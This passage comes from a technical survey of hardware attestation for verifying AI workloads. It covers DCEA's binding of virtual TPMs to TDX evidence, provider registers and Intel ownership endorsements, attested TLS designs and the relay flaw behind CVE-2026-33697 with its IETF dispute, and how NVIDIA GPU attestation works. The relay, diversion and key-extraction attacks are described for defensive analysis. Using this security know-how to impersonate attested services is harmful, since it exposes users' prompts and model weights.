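The hash shows which key the virtual machine accepted, but the virtual machine received that key through the host. Sealing excludes hosts running unapproved software, but it cannot distinguish between two servers running the same approved software. The verifier must therefore also rely on the approved software to connect each virtual TPM only to virtual machines on its own server. People can check this only if they can inspect the software, and Rezabek and colleagues recommend that the hypervisor and the server's firmware be open source.

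Each virtual machine also needs its own key. If the host starts two machines from a saved copy that already contains a key, a verifier cannot tell them apart, much as with cloned SGX enclaves. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public register of attestation keys that would reveal duplicates.

### The attacks considered and the proof

Rezabek and colleagues consider six classes of attack by a host that controls all the software but cannot touch the hardware. They regard the relay attack as the main threat and the other five as ways to prepare or hide it. All six apply on bare metal, but Rezabek and colleagues consider only forgery and inconsistent measurements relevant in the managed setting, because they assume the provider operates the host and the virtual TPM properly.

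| Attack | What the verifier might wrongly accept | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | TPM answers from the data centre for a virtual machine that runs elsewhere | Nonce in both quotes, sealed key |
| Forgery | An invented TPM quote or invented register values | Sealed key |
| Inconsistent measurements | Registers from a machine that started other software | Comparison of the registers |
| Interception | Messages altered between the virtual machine and the TPM | Signatures from the hardware |
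| Substituted identity | Another machine's certificate or another signing key | Certificate chain, hash of the key |
| Compromised component | Quotes from an altered virtual TPM | Key sealed to the measured software |

The paper supports these defences with a proof in the universal composability framework, which establishes security by comparing a protocol with an imaginary, perfect service. Here, that service is a TEE that can certify that it is in the cloud. According to the theorem, no observer can distinguish an ordinary TEE running DCEA from the perfect service, even if an attacker controls the host.

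To prove this, Rezabek and colleagues construct a simulator, an algorithm that has access only to the perfect service but reproduces everything the attacker would see in the real protocol. The simulator keeps its own model of the TPM and its registers, so a host with the wrong software cannot use the sealed key in the simulation, just as in reality. If the simulation is faithful, a relay attack that succeeded against DCEA would also have to succeed against the perfect service, which by definition never certifies a machine outside the cloud.

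The conclusion is that whenever a verifier accepts the combined evidence, the virtual machine and the virtual TPM are on the same physical machine. The proof assumes that the TPM has no flaws and that the provider certified the right TPMs. It covers only attackers who choose in advance which parties to corrupt. One step relies on a conjecture from AGATE, the formal model of TEEs that the proof builds on. The proof does not cover physical tampering, supply-chain sabotage or undiscovered hardware flaws.

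The protocol adds a modest delay. Over 500 runs of each operation, a quote took about 0.55 seconds from a physical TPM and 0.3 seconds from a virtual one. A TDX quote took about 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud and 1.1 seconds on a local bare-metal server, and comparing the registers took about 0.2 seconds. Rezabek and colleagues put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds, which is close to the sum for the managed setting. The bare-metal figures add up to nearly 1.9 seconds. These are sums of separate measurements, some from different machines, not timings of the whole protocol. Either delay would be tolerable for a check at the start of a session, and the machine can prepare the two quotes in parallel.

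Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, add that time limits on simultaneous challenges would expose long relay paths. Their measurements give little support for this, because the physical TPM's response times fluctuated and included large outliers. Parno rejected distance bounding for TPMs because of the same problem.

### How far to trust the owner of the building

DCEA's economic argument depends on the provider having no stake in what the verifier wants to find out. This condition plausibly holds when a small AI company rents servers from a large cloud provider, but it fails when a developer trains models in its own data centres, because the party under examination then also guards the hardware and certifies the TPMs. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that another authority could vouch for privately owned machines by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and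 records from intrusion detectors. A regulator using this approach would need inspectors in addition to cryptographic checks.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes a good case for trusting large cloud providers to prevent physical attacks. Their data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, and several people would have to keep quiet for attack hardware to be installed unnoticed. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, as arguing that a provider would be foolish to steal from its customers when one whistleblower could destroy the business. In Glaze's view, the real purpose of confidential computing is to make it too difficult technically for anyone to compel a provider to disclose customers' data.

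The post's author worries more about governments. A legal order could force a provider to use its control of the host software, the network or firmware updates, and customers might never learn of it. DCEA's bare-metal setting would reveal changes to the measured host software, but it would not detect a provider that helps issue false certificates.

Records can also go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that an approved machine could leave its data centre and still pass verification until its endorsement expires or the provider corrects the inventory. The evidence shows that the machine belonged to the provider at one time, so the verifier must trust the provider to track it afterward.

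DCEA also needs particular hardware. AMD's SEV-SNP has a single measurement register, which, according to Google, covers the virtual firmware and the starting state of the virtual processors. It has no equivalent of the TDX registers that record the boot loader and kernel, so most of the TPM's measurements have no counterpart to be compared with. Arm's design has suitable registers, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commercially available machines that used it. Microsoft's Azure offers TDX but places an extra layer of software beneath the customer's operating system, so the TDX measurements cover that layer while the virtual TPM's measurements cover the customer's system. Of the five clouds that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google's fully supported both the managed and the bare-metal settings.

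### Registers of known machines

Google has since introduced a simpler check for its own cloud. *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public register of Google's TDX servers. The verifier takes the processor's identifier from the certificate in the TDX quote and looks it up in the register. An entry gives the server's region or zone and the time when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also puts a hash of the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's number in another field of the quote, so that a quote from one virtual machine cannot pass for another's. Google's software fills in this field, so the verifier should rely on it only after finding the server in the register.

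Flashbots has added this check to its verification software. In its announcement, the company said it would prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt, and named Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a platform ownership endorsement as a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The machine's quote contains an identifier called the Platform Instance Identity, and the verifier checks that the endorsement contains the same one. Intel provides open-source tools for creating and checking endorsements, but the owner or a company acting for the owner signs them, so the verifier must decide in advance whose signatures to accept. A small hosting company can issue endorsements on the same terms as Google, but they are only as trustworthy as the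 company's reputation and physical security.

Intel's tool gives each endorsement a lifetime of five years by default, and the format has no way to revoke an individual endorsement. A machine that left its data centre soon after endorsement could therefore keep passing the check for years. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes and resetting a machine when it changes hands, which gives it a new identity that does not match the old endorsement. However, a dishonest owner can skip the reset and keep the old identity.

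An ownership endorsement does not cover the host software. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think such an endorsement may be enough when one company owns the server and manages the host, or when contracts bind the companies involved. They favour DCEA when these parties do not trust one another, because someone can use a modified hypervisor to try to infer secrets from a confidential virtual machine even on properly endorsed hardware.

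The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies and blockchain projects, uses human witnesses when the hosting company will not sign anything. Alliance member zkVerify (2025) describes the first ceremony, at which participants attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. They sent random challenges, verified the TDX quotes as they arrived and compared hashes of the results. Having witnesses check each processor would be slow for a large AI data centre, but it might be practical for a few machines that inspectors already visit.

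### Whether open networks can do without an endorser

Some blockchain networks hoped to avoid endorsers and be permissionless, meaning that anyone with a valid attestation could run a machine on the network and receive its secrets. The stolen keys undermined this plan. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, researchers joined a test version of one such network, Secret Network, with a false attestation and received the secret seed that its machines share. They recommended that networks require further permission before trusting a new machine. The post reports that every network that published a response already had such controls or added them.

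It proposes opening networks to any machine with a valid attestation and an endorsement of its physical custody. Secret Network already does something similar by admitting machines hosted on Azure without individual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are. Other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote.

One reader objected that the post first explains why nobody should trust TEEs with anything valuable and then asks everyone to trust a few cloud companies. The author replied that the 2025 attacks concerned machines that an attacker physically held, and that custody by a cloud company removes that condition. This answers the objection for outside attackers, but the author conceded that it does not answer the concern about governments. Another reader disputed that a gatekeeper always makes a network more centralised, arguing that existing members could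 jointly vet newcomers and so prevent one operator from joining under many names.

Having several operators run the same computation makes a false result easier to detect, since one honest operator is enough to reveal it. But if the operators all hold the same secret, any one of them could leak it. An AI verifier that only wants to confirm a test score could therefore tolerate some machines whose custody is in doubt, provided that others repeat the test. Those machines would be unacceptable to a developer that has to load its unreleased weights on all of them, because a single leak would expose the weights.

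Eliminating the need for endorsers entirely would require hardware that protects its keys even from its owner. Researchers are working on chips that regenerate a key from tiny physical variations in the silicon. Probing the chip would tend to destroy those variations. Such hardware will probably take years, according to the post.

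## Linking an attestation to the connection it arrives on

A verifier can know which machine produced a quote and who guards that machine, yet still be exchanging data with a different machine. The quote describes the attested environment but doesn't show where the TLS connection that delivered it ends. Traffic to a cloud service usually passes through gateways and load balancers before reaching the program that answers. If the TLS connection ends at a machine outside the attested environment, whoever controls that machine can read everything the client sends.

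*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* calls the resulting failure an endpoint-substitution relay. The client connects to the attacker's machine, which reads the request, passes it to the genuine service and returns the service's answer. Because the answer is correct, the client has no reason to suspect that anyone has read the request. For an AI service, the request might be a confidential prompt or a regulator's unpublished test questions.

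Attested TLS should prevent transplanted attestations by tying the evidence to the channel. Designs differ in what exactly they tie it to, and in 2026 that choice led to a series of security advisories and a public dispute.

### From platform certificates to RA-TLS

*Linking Remote Attestation to Secure Tunnel Endpoints* (Kenneth Goldman, Ronald Perez and Reiner Sailer, 2006) addressed the problem with a platform certificate, according to the summary in *Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, USENIX Annual Technical Conference, 2025). A certificate authority signs the certificate, which links the machine's TLS key to its attestation key, so the client can check that the channel and the quote belong together. But the certificate outlives any single connection. If the TLS private key leaks, whoever has it can present the same certificate together with evidence from the genuine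 machine.

Intel's design of 2018 did without the certificate authority. Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, have the enclave generate a new TLS key pair every time it starts and put a hash of the public key in the report data field:

report data = H(TLS public key)

The enclave then places the attestation in a certificate that it signs itself. When a client connects, it checks that the hash in the attestation matches the certificate's key. This design, RA-TLS, needs no change to the TLS protocol or to existing libraries, and Intel built prototypes for three widely used libraries. The enclave never stores the private key, which makes a leak less likely. But a self-signed certificate doesn't connect the key to a domain name, so the client learns what software is answering but not whose server it is.

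The safety-test prototype by Schnabl and colleagues uses the same idea by having its enclave attest the key that users encrypt their questions with. All these designs bind the evidence to a key and only indirectly to a connection, so anyone who obtains the private key can use the genuine evidence on another machine.

### Before, during or after the handshake

A TLS 1.3 connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server proves its identity.

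1. The client sends a message called ClientHello with a random number and a key share g^x, where x is a secret number that it has just generated.
2. The server answers with ServerHello, which contains its own random number and key share g^y. Both sides can now compute the shared secret g^xy. An eavesdropper who sees only the two key shares cannot. This method is called Diffie–Hellman key agreement.
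3. From the shared secret and the two messages, both sides derive handshake traffic keys, which encrypt the rest of the handshake.
4. The server sends its certificate and signs a hash of the messages so far with the certificate's private key. It ends with a message called Finished, which confirms that it has derived the right keys.
5. Both sides derive application traffic keys from the shared secret and all the messages up to the server's Finished. The client sends its own Finished, and the application's data can follow.

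The numbers x and y are new for each connection, while the certificate's key may stay in use for months. Someone who steals that key can impersonate the server in later connections but cannot decrypt sessions between the client and the real server.

*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) classifies attested TLS by when the hardware signs the evidence. In pre-handshake attestation, such as RA-TLS, the hardware signs before the connection exists, so the same attestation can be used for many connections and cannot include anything specific to one of them. In intra-handshake attestation, also known as early attestation, the hardware signs during the handshake, so the evidence can include values from the hello messages. In post-handshake attestation, the client opens an ordinary TLS connection and then requests evidence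 over it, by which time all the session's keys exist.

### Diversion and relay

An attacker can exploit a weak link between an attestation and its connection in two ways. In a diversion attack, according to SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, the attacker silently redirects a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine. In a relay attack, the attacker supplies evidence from a machine other than the one at the end of the channel. A diverted client may receive evidence from the machine it has reached, for example one with an extracted attestation key, but it mistakes that machine for the intended server.

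An ordinary certificate helps against diversion because it names the server. In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend checking both a certificate and an attestation. They warn that attestation alone can allow impersonation, especially if a whole class of hardware has an undisclosed flaw. Once an attacker has the certificate's private key, the certificate gives no protection against a relay, and protection depends entirely on how the evidence is linked to the channel.

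### Seven values and three levels of binding

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven values that a server could put in report data during the handshake. They modelled each one in ProVerif, which, like Tamarin, searches for attacks on a protocol. Their attacker controls the network and may also learn the server's TLS private key. They started from a version of the protocol in which they had fixed the diversion attacks, so that the results would show only relay attacks.

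They distinguish three levels of binding by the secret to which the evidence belongs:

- Level 1 is the shared secret g^xy.
- Level 2 is the client's handshake traffic key, which depends on the shared secret and on both complete hello messages.
- Level 3 is the client's application traffic key, which also depends on the rest of the handshake up to the server's Finished.

A binding reaches a level if the following rule holds for the secret at that level:

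client accepts evidence e with secret s, and server produces e with secret s′ → s = s′

If s and s′ can differ, the client's channel might not end at the server that produced the evidence. A binding that achieves level 3 also achieves the other two levels. Level 3 matters most in practice because the application traffic key encrypts the client's data.

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697 of CVSS 7.5)* (Sardar, 2026) gives the level each value reached. Two of the values are nonces. The TLS nonce is the random number in every ClientHello, and the attestation nonce is a separate number the client sends for the quote. The early exporter is a value that TLS can derive from the ClientHello before the server replies.

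| Value in report data | Level reached | What it leaves open | Where it was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. TLS nonce | None | Anyone can forward the number to a genuine machine | Meta's AI, original specification |
| 2. Attestation nonce | None | The same | |
| 3. Early exporter | 1 | The evidence is tied to the client's opening message but not to the finished session | |
| 4. Server's public key | None | Anyone with a copy of the private key can pass for the server | |
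| 5. Values 2 and 3 | 1 | As for value 3, although the evidence is fresh | |
| 6. Values 2 and 4 | None | As for value 4, although the evidence is fresh | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, and Meta's AI after an update |
| 7. Values 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | The evidence is still not tied to the keys that protect the data | An earlier IETF draft |

All seven allowed relay attacks. The public key fails only if the private key can leak, because nobody else can complete the handshake with that key while it stays inside the environment. Weinhold and colleagues likewise say that the earlier designs they reviewed all resist relays as long as neither the TLS key nor the attestation key leaks.

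The result for the early exporter is harder to interpret. Sheffer and colleagues point out that in an ordinary handshake the early exporter's value contains no secret and nothing from the server. It is not obvious how such a value could tie evidence to a shared secret that depends on both sides' key shares.

Sardar also proposed a new value for use during the handshake, and it reached level 2. None of the values reached level 3, and he concluded that doing so may be impossible during the handshake without further assumptions. In March 2026 he asked the Crypto Forum Research Group, which advises the IETF on cryptography, for guidance on whether level 2 might be good enough. By July he and his colleagues had decided that it was not, because the client has not yet authenticated the server at that stage of the handshake.

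The model covers connections in which only the server authenticates itself and the two sides share no key beforehand. Most people use the web this way, but the results do not automatically extend to connections in which both sides present certificates.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the affected products

The analysis led to CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities known as the CVE list. It concerns Cocos AI, a platform that runs AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, the vulnerability affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware. The attestation evidence was tied to the server's temporary TLS key but not to the TLS channel, so a client could accept a connection to someone else who had the key. The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

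The practical danger depends on how hard it is to obtain the key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* says this requires physical access or an advanced attack that infers secrets from the processor's behaviour. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) stress that the protection fails "even without physical access". The two accounts are compatible if an attacker can carry out the second kind of attack remotely. Sardar and colleagues add that an attacker could guess the key if the virtual machine generated it from poor random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for instance, could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. Sardar and colleagues do not claim that this has compromised any particular implementation of attested TLS.

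An attacker who can read a key from protected memory can perhaps read users' data there as well. Stealing the key adds to the harm because, after a single theft, the attacker can impersonate the attested service from another machine for as long as clients accept evidence for that key.

Sardar and his colleagues told Cocos AI about the flaw in October 2025 and told the IETF in January 2026. Cocos AI accepted in its public response, *TLS and TEEs*, that the formal analysis had proved its design and three others vulnerable to relay attacks. The table shows what had happened to each product by September 2026, according to Sardar and his colleagues.

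| Product | Developments |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in December 2025, published an advisory in March 2026 and two more in August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Declared vulnerable on 17 July and archived five days later |
| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Published an advisory on relay attacks on 29 July; still vulnerable in the critics' analysis |
| Privasys | Acknowledged the flaw in July, published seven advisories in September and moved two of its libraries to post-handshake attestation |
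| Meta's AI | Updated its specification to a different binding; still vulnerable in the critics' analysis |

One of Cocos AI's August advisories describes a more basic failure, in which the client's software could accept evidence on AMD hardware even if the report data was empty or missing. The choice of value for this field matters only if the verifier rejects evidence without one.

Sardar and colleagues count 14 published entries against early attestation, but the evidence is less varied than readers might expect from that count. Three describe the original flaw in Cocos AI: the company's advisory, the CVE entry and the matching entry in the European Union's database. Seven are Privasys's advisories for related components. Another, judging by its title, concerns the undetected substitution of software images, which is a problem with measurement rather than with the connection.

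Their comparison with attacks on hardware is also weaker than it looks, because a low or missing score does not mean that an attack does little damage. They cite the score of 7.5 as a sign that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, since none of the hardware attacks they list scores above 5.9. Two of those attacks, including TEE.fail, have no score and are physical attacks of a kind that Intel and AMD treat as out of scope.

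An older IETF draft for attested TLS was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July 2026. A year earlier, *Separate but Together*, which shares five authors with the draft, had acknowledged that the draft linked the attestation to the TLS private key. If that key leaked, an attacker could create the link on another machine.

### Including the session's secret

Weinhold and colleagues designed TLS+RA so that a leaked TLS key would not undermine the attestation. Their server attests during the handshake and gives the hardware a value that they call a linking hash:

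linking hash = H(handshake messages ∥ shared secret)

The handshake messages include the client's attestation nonce, so the hash also shows that the evidence is fresh. An attacker in the middle has one connection with the client and another with the genuine server. The two connections have different shared secrets, so the client computes a different hash from the one in the evidence and ends the handshake. Stealing the certificate's key does not help the attacker, because each connection's shared secret comes from its own numbers x and y.

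TLS derives the handshake traffic keys from the same inputs as the linking hash, so the hash corresponds to level 2 in Sardar's terms. The certificate and the attestation are each linked to the session separately. The certificate still identifies the server if the attestation key leaks, provided the environment still protects its memory, and the attestation still identifies the software if the certificate's key leaks. The design does not protect against an attacker who has both keys. It also requires the TLS code to run inside the attested environment.

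TLS libraries normally release values derived from the session's secret only after the handshake, so Weinhold and colleagues had to add a function to OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, to obtain the hash earlier. The messages still use the standard format.

Most of the added time goes into producing and checking the evidence. An AMD SEV-SNP machine took 6 milliseconds to produce a report, while a separate TPM chip attached to a Raspberry Pi took 210 milliseconds. Over a connection with a delay of 80 milliseconds in each direction, roughly the delay between continents, the handshake took 5 percent longer than an ordinary TLS handshake with the AMD machine and about 30 percent longer with the TPM. The handshake also carried more data, for example 6.4 kibibytes instead of 1.5 with a TPM built into an Intel processor. Once the connection was open, data moved as fast as over ordinary TLS.

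For comparison, Weinhold and colleagues rebuilt an older approach that exchanges the attestation after the TLS handshake is complete. It needs twice as many round trips, and on the AMD machine it more than doubled connection setup time when the network delay was 10 milliseconds or more. Designs that then put a second encrypted channel inside the first also slow down all later data transfer.

### Attesting after the handshake

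Sardar's preferred remedy requires the extra round trip. It uses the TLS exporter, a standard function that turns the session's secret into further values that only the two ends can compute. After an ordinary handshake, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The client sends a request that contains a new attestation nonce.
2. The server derives a value E from the session's secret and the nonce.
3. The server puts a hash of its public key and E in report data and obtains a quote.
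4. The server returns a certificate with the quote, a signature and a closing message. The signature and the closing message each depend on a further exporter value.
5. The client derives E from its own copy of the session's secret and checks that everything matches.

The formulas for the second and third steps are

E = TLS-Exporter("attestationRD", nonce, length)

report data = H(server's public key ∥ E)

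As in TLS+RA, an attacker with two connections has two different secrets and therefore two different values of E. But here the server has already completed the handshake, so the evidence belongs to a session in which the client has authenticated the server.

The method builds on exported authenticators, an existing TLS extension for proving identity over an open connection. Usama and Tiru (2026), who presented the design to an IETF working group in March, considered this an advantage because researchers have already verified the underlying mechanism. The method leaves the handshake unchanged and lets the client repeat the request later, which matters for long connections.

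The weak point is the interval between the end of the handshake and the arrival of the evidence, when TLS already allows the client to send data. According to the IETF's *SEAT*, the minutes of a November 2025 meeting, Paul Wouters asked how a protocol would stop an application from using the connection before the attestation had succeeded, and he doubted that the formal analyses covered this. The application itself has to wait, and a badly written one could send its secrets too early.

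Sardar believes that post-handshake attestation can reach level 3, but the published results prove only that the alternatives fail. In an April 2026 talk, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar said the formal analysis of the new design was still in progress.

### Services that cannot change their software

TLS+RA changes the TLS library, and post-handshake attestation requires support from the application or the library at both ends. Many cloud services run software that their operators do not want to touch. TLSLatch, the design in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, adds attestation from outside. Its binding uses the server's key share Y = g^y:

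report data = H(role ∥ group ∥ Y)

The role is "server", and the group is the mathematical setting the two sides agreed on for the key exchange. All three items are public, so TLSLatch can read them from the network traffic without access to the TLS library's secrets.

An agent inside the confidential virtual machine watches outgoing handshakes and records each key share along with the local connection that sent it. It requests quotes only for key shares it has recorded. A second agent, on the client's computer, lets the ClientHello through and then holds back everything else the client sends. When the evidence arrives, this agent compares it with the key share the client received. If they match, it releases the data and stops intervening. The application therefore cannot send anything confidential before the check succeeds, which answers Wouters's question for this design.

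The argument for its security is a handwritten proof, which explicitly assumes that the virtual machine's kernel, TLS library and agent are all approved software and that the secret number y never leaves the machine. The proof covers only full handshakes, not the shortcuts by which TLS resumes an earlier session or sends data in its first message. It also does not cover an attacker who runs a different environment that the client's policy accepts and that reveals its users' requests. The client needs an independent certificate check to recognise that this is the wrong service.

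The same paper compares earlier designs by which secret an attacker would have to copy to imitate the attested server on an ordinary machine, and by how long evidence for that secret remains useful.

| Design | Secret that must stay protected | Lifetime of the binding |
|---|---|---|
| Platform certificate (2006) | The service's TLS key | Long |
| RA-TLS (2018) | The enclave's TLS key | Until the operator renews it |
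| Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service | The server's key for agreeing on session keys | Until the operator renews it |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The server's key for decrypting requests | Until the operator renews it |
| TLS+RA (2025) | The number y of the current session | One session |
| TLSLatch (2026) | The number y of the current session | One session |

Clients of the two AI services in the table encrypt each request to a server key they have checked by attestation, so the request's secrecy does not depend on the outer TLS connection. A gateway can terminate that connection without being able to read the request. A stolen TLS certificate would not be enough to read it either, although the server's own key remains worth stealing until it is replaced.

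Tests of TLSLatch used virtual machines on processors from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon. A one-kilobyte request took 6.09 milliseconds from a Linux client, 13.04 from Windows and 10.53 from macOS, which was 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds longer than with ordinary TLS. The same request took 6.10 milliseconds with TLS+RA on Linux, so working from outside the library added almost no time. For 64-megabyte transfers, TLSLatch increased the time by 0.4 to 4.6 percent.

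Busy services face a tighter limit because the hardware takes about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each report. With 64 requests in progress at once, TLSLatch handled 271 requests per second and TLS+RA handled 291. A batch version of TLSLatch, which covers several seconds' worth of connections with one report, handled 2,894 requests per second, or 94 percent of the rate for ordinary TLS. However, confirmation came on average more than four seconds after the earliest connection in a batch, when the data had already left the client. Batching therefore cannot protect a secret prompt, though it might be acceptable to an auditor who reviews connections afterward.

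### The dispute in the IETF

The IETF has a working group for combining attestation with secure channels, called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport). Its members disagree about whether attestation belongs in the handshake. Sheffer and colleagues have proposed a new form of early attestation to replace the withdrawn draft. It uses a value called a binder:

base = KDF(0, H(ClientHello … ServerHello))

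binder = KDF(base, H(server's public key))

KDF is TLS's standard function for deriving keys. The zero replaces the secret it would normally take, so the binder contains only public information.

They argue that the binder does not need to be secret. Each side contributes a new random number and a new key share, so neither can make two connections produce the same hello messages, and evidence for one connection will not match any other. An eavesdropper can copy the messages but cannot use them to complete a handshake without knowing x or y. They therefore claim that the binder is as resistant to relays as an exporter value. They could not use an exporter value anyway, because it does not exist until the handshake is over.

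They also see practical benefits in keeping the whole protocol in the TLS layer. The protocol's security then does not depend on each application's code, and both sides know the attestation result as soon as the connection opens. Existing applications would need at most a configuration change.

Sardar and colleagues reply that a binder without a shared secret cannot prevent relay attacks. Sardar (2026) reports in an earlier version of their document that a ProVerif model and a handwritten mathematical proof both show the new draft to be insecure, and that some members of the group reproduced the weakness with the published model. He also argues that most applications need repeated attestation, and therefore a post-handshake method anyway, so early attestation would add complexity without any new security property. Sheffer and colleagues have not yet settled how a server would renew its attestation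 on an open connection, but one of their options is to reconnect.

Much of the disagreement seems to stem from what each side assumes about the attested environment. Sheffer and colleagues concede that if the TLS code runs outside the environment, a compromised host could submit a binder of its choice and receive valid-looking evidence. They rely on the environment to check the binder against the TLS key it holds, but note that some existing hardware signs any value it receives without checking it. They claim only that the protocol by itself shows that the environment knows the TLS key. The platform has to ensure that the key was created in the environment and never leaves it, and that the TLS code doesn't leak session keys. The critics model what happens when the key does leak.

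Four of the five people who wrote the early-attestation draft also co-wrote *Separate but Together* with Sardar. *Separate but Together* warned that a hash of the handshake messages alone would contain only public information and so allow relay attacks. Their current position is hard to reconcile with that warning unless the environment reliably controls what it signs. TLSLatch, which also signs a public value, gives their position some support, but it depends on an agent that attests only to key shares from its own machine.

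Neither side has finished proving its own proposal secure. Sheffer and colleagues say their protocol still needs formal validation, and Sardar's analysis of the post-handshake design was incomplete in April. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* is the critics' own draft, not an official warning, and the IETF describes all such drafts as work in progress.

The two camps also overlap. Sheffer presented the post-handshake draft to the group in November 2025, and *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) has authors from both camps. Another draft, the IETF's *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026), collects the members' opinions to help them reach a consensus.

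The critics published their document in September 2026, when the early-attestation proposal was in its August version. Neither document is a standard, so an AI verification scheme that uses attested TLS must specify its own binding. A regulator that connects to a test server only occasionally can accept the extra round trip of post-handshake attestation, provided that its software sends nothing confidential until the evidence has passed verification. A public AI service with many short connections has more reason to do the check inside the handshake, but a leaked TLS key would also do it more harm.

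## Linking an accelerator's report to the computer that uses it

Attested TLS can show that a connection ends inside an approved confidential virtual machine (CVM). But most AI computation happens outside the CVM, on a graphics processor (GPU), and the CPU's quote does not cover the GPU. A developer could pass the checks on the machine, the building and the connection and still run the model on a GPU whose memory the host's administrator can read.

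Disks and network cards pose less of a problem because the CVM can encrypt data before handing it over, and the device never needs the key. A GPU has to compute on the data, so it needs the data unencrypted. Confidential computing must therefore extend to the GPU itself. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPUs with this protection in its Hopper generation (including the H100) and kept it in the Blackwell generation (including the B200).

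NVIDIA has published few details of how the protection works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) inferred how the system works by monitoring the drivers on an H100 and comparing what they saw with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

### How a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine

A GPU contains several small processors that manage its security. They start in a fixed order:

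1. The Foundation Security Processor starts after its permanent boot code has checked its firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip checks the firmware too.
2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the CVM, supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signature before this firmware runs.
3. The Secure Processor starts last. NVIDIA designed it specifically for confidential computing.

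The driver and the GPU System Processor then open an encrypted session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating hardware devices and agreeing on keys with them. They use one shared secret to derive 44 keys for different channels and directions.

The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so data passes through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The CVM encrypts the data and places it in the buffer, and the GPU copies it into a protected region of its own memory and decrypts it there. Results return the same way. A firewall keeps the host out of the protected region and away from most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register positions from the host's side, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 returned values. No public document explains what those registers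 do.

The encrypted session also has gaps. Gu and colleagues found that encryption or signatures protected the commands and bulk data they could inspect, but that some metadata, timing and completion signals remained visible to the host. In some cases, the host might be able to reorder or repeat operations. The path that matters most for AI carries model weights and users' data through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, so the researchers could not inspect it and could only infer what protection it should have.

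### What the GPU's report covers

NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU during manufacture and certifies the identity key that goes with it. When the GPU starts, it combines the secret with measurements of its firmware:

attestation key = Derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports. The attestation key changes if the measured firmware changes.

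*EnclaveX* (2026) describes how a verifier sends a nonce and the GPU returns a signed report that includes it. Gu and colleagues describe how the verifier then checks the report. The verifier traces a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any of them has been revoked. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of acceptable hashes for the driver and firmware versions named in the report, and compares those hashes with the report's 64 measurements. NVIDIA also offers these checks as an online service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).

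| What the verifier wants to know | Does the GPU's report show it? | What else could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware | Yes | |
| Whether confidential mode is on | Yes | |
| Whether the driver is sound | No | Measurements of the CVM |
| Which program and model the GPU is running | No | Measurements of the CVM, with a hash of the weights |
| Which CVM or CPU is using the GPU | No | A link made by the CVM |

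The driver entry is easy to misunderstand because a typical verification result includes a driver version and a series of passed driver checks. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a report by the security company CENSUS, explains that the GPU measures the firmware it receives from the driver but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could load approved firmware and then interfere with the encrypted session. Evidence about the driver must therefore come from the CPU side, for example from Linux features that check files against known hashes.

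### A genuine report from another computer

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that corresponds to the last row of the table. After an extracted attestation key had made the CPU's evidence untrustworthy, applications accepted an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer while their workloads ran without any TEE protection. The GPU's report was genuine, but it did not identify the CVM or CPU using the GPU. The applications relied on the CPU's evidence for that link.

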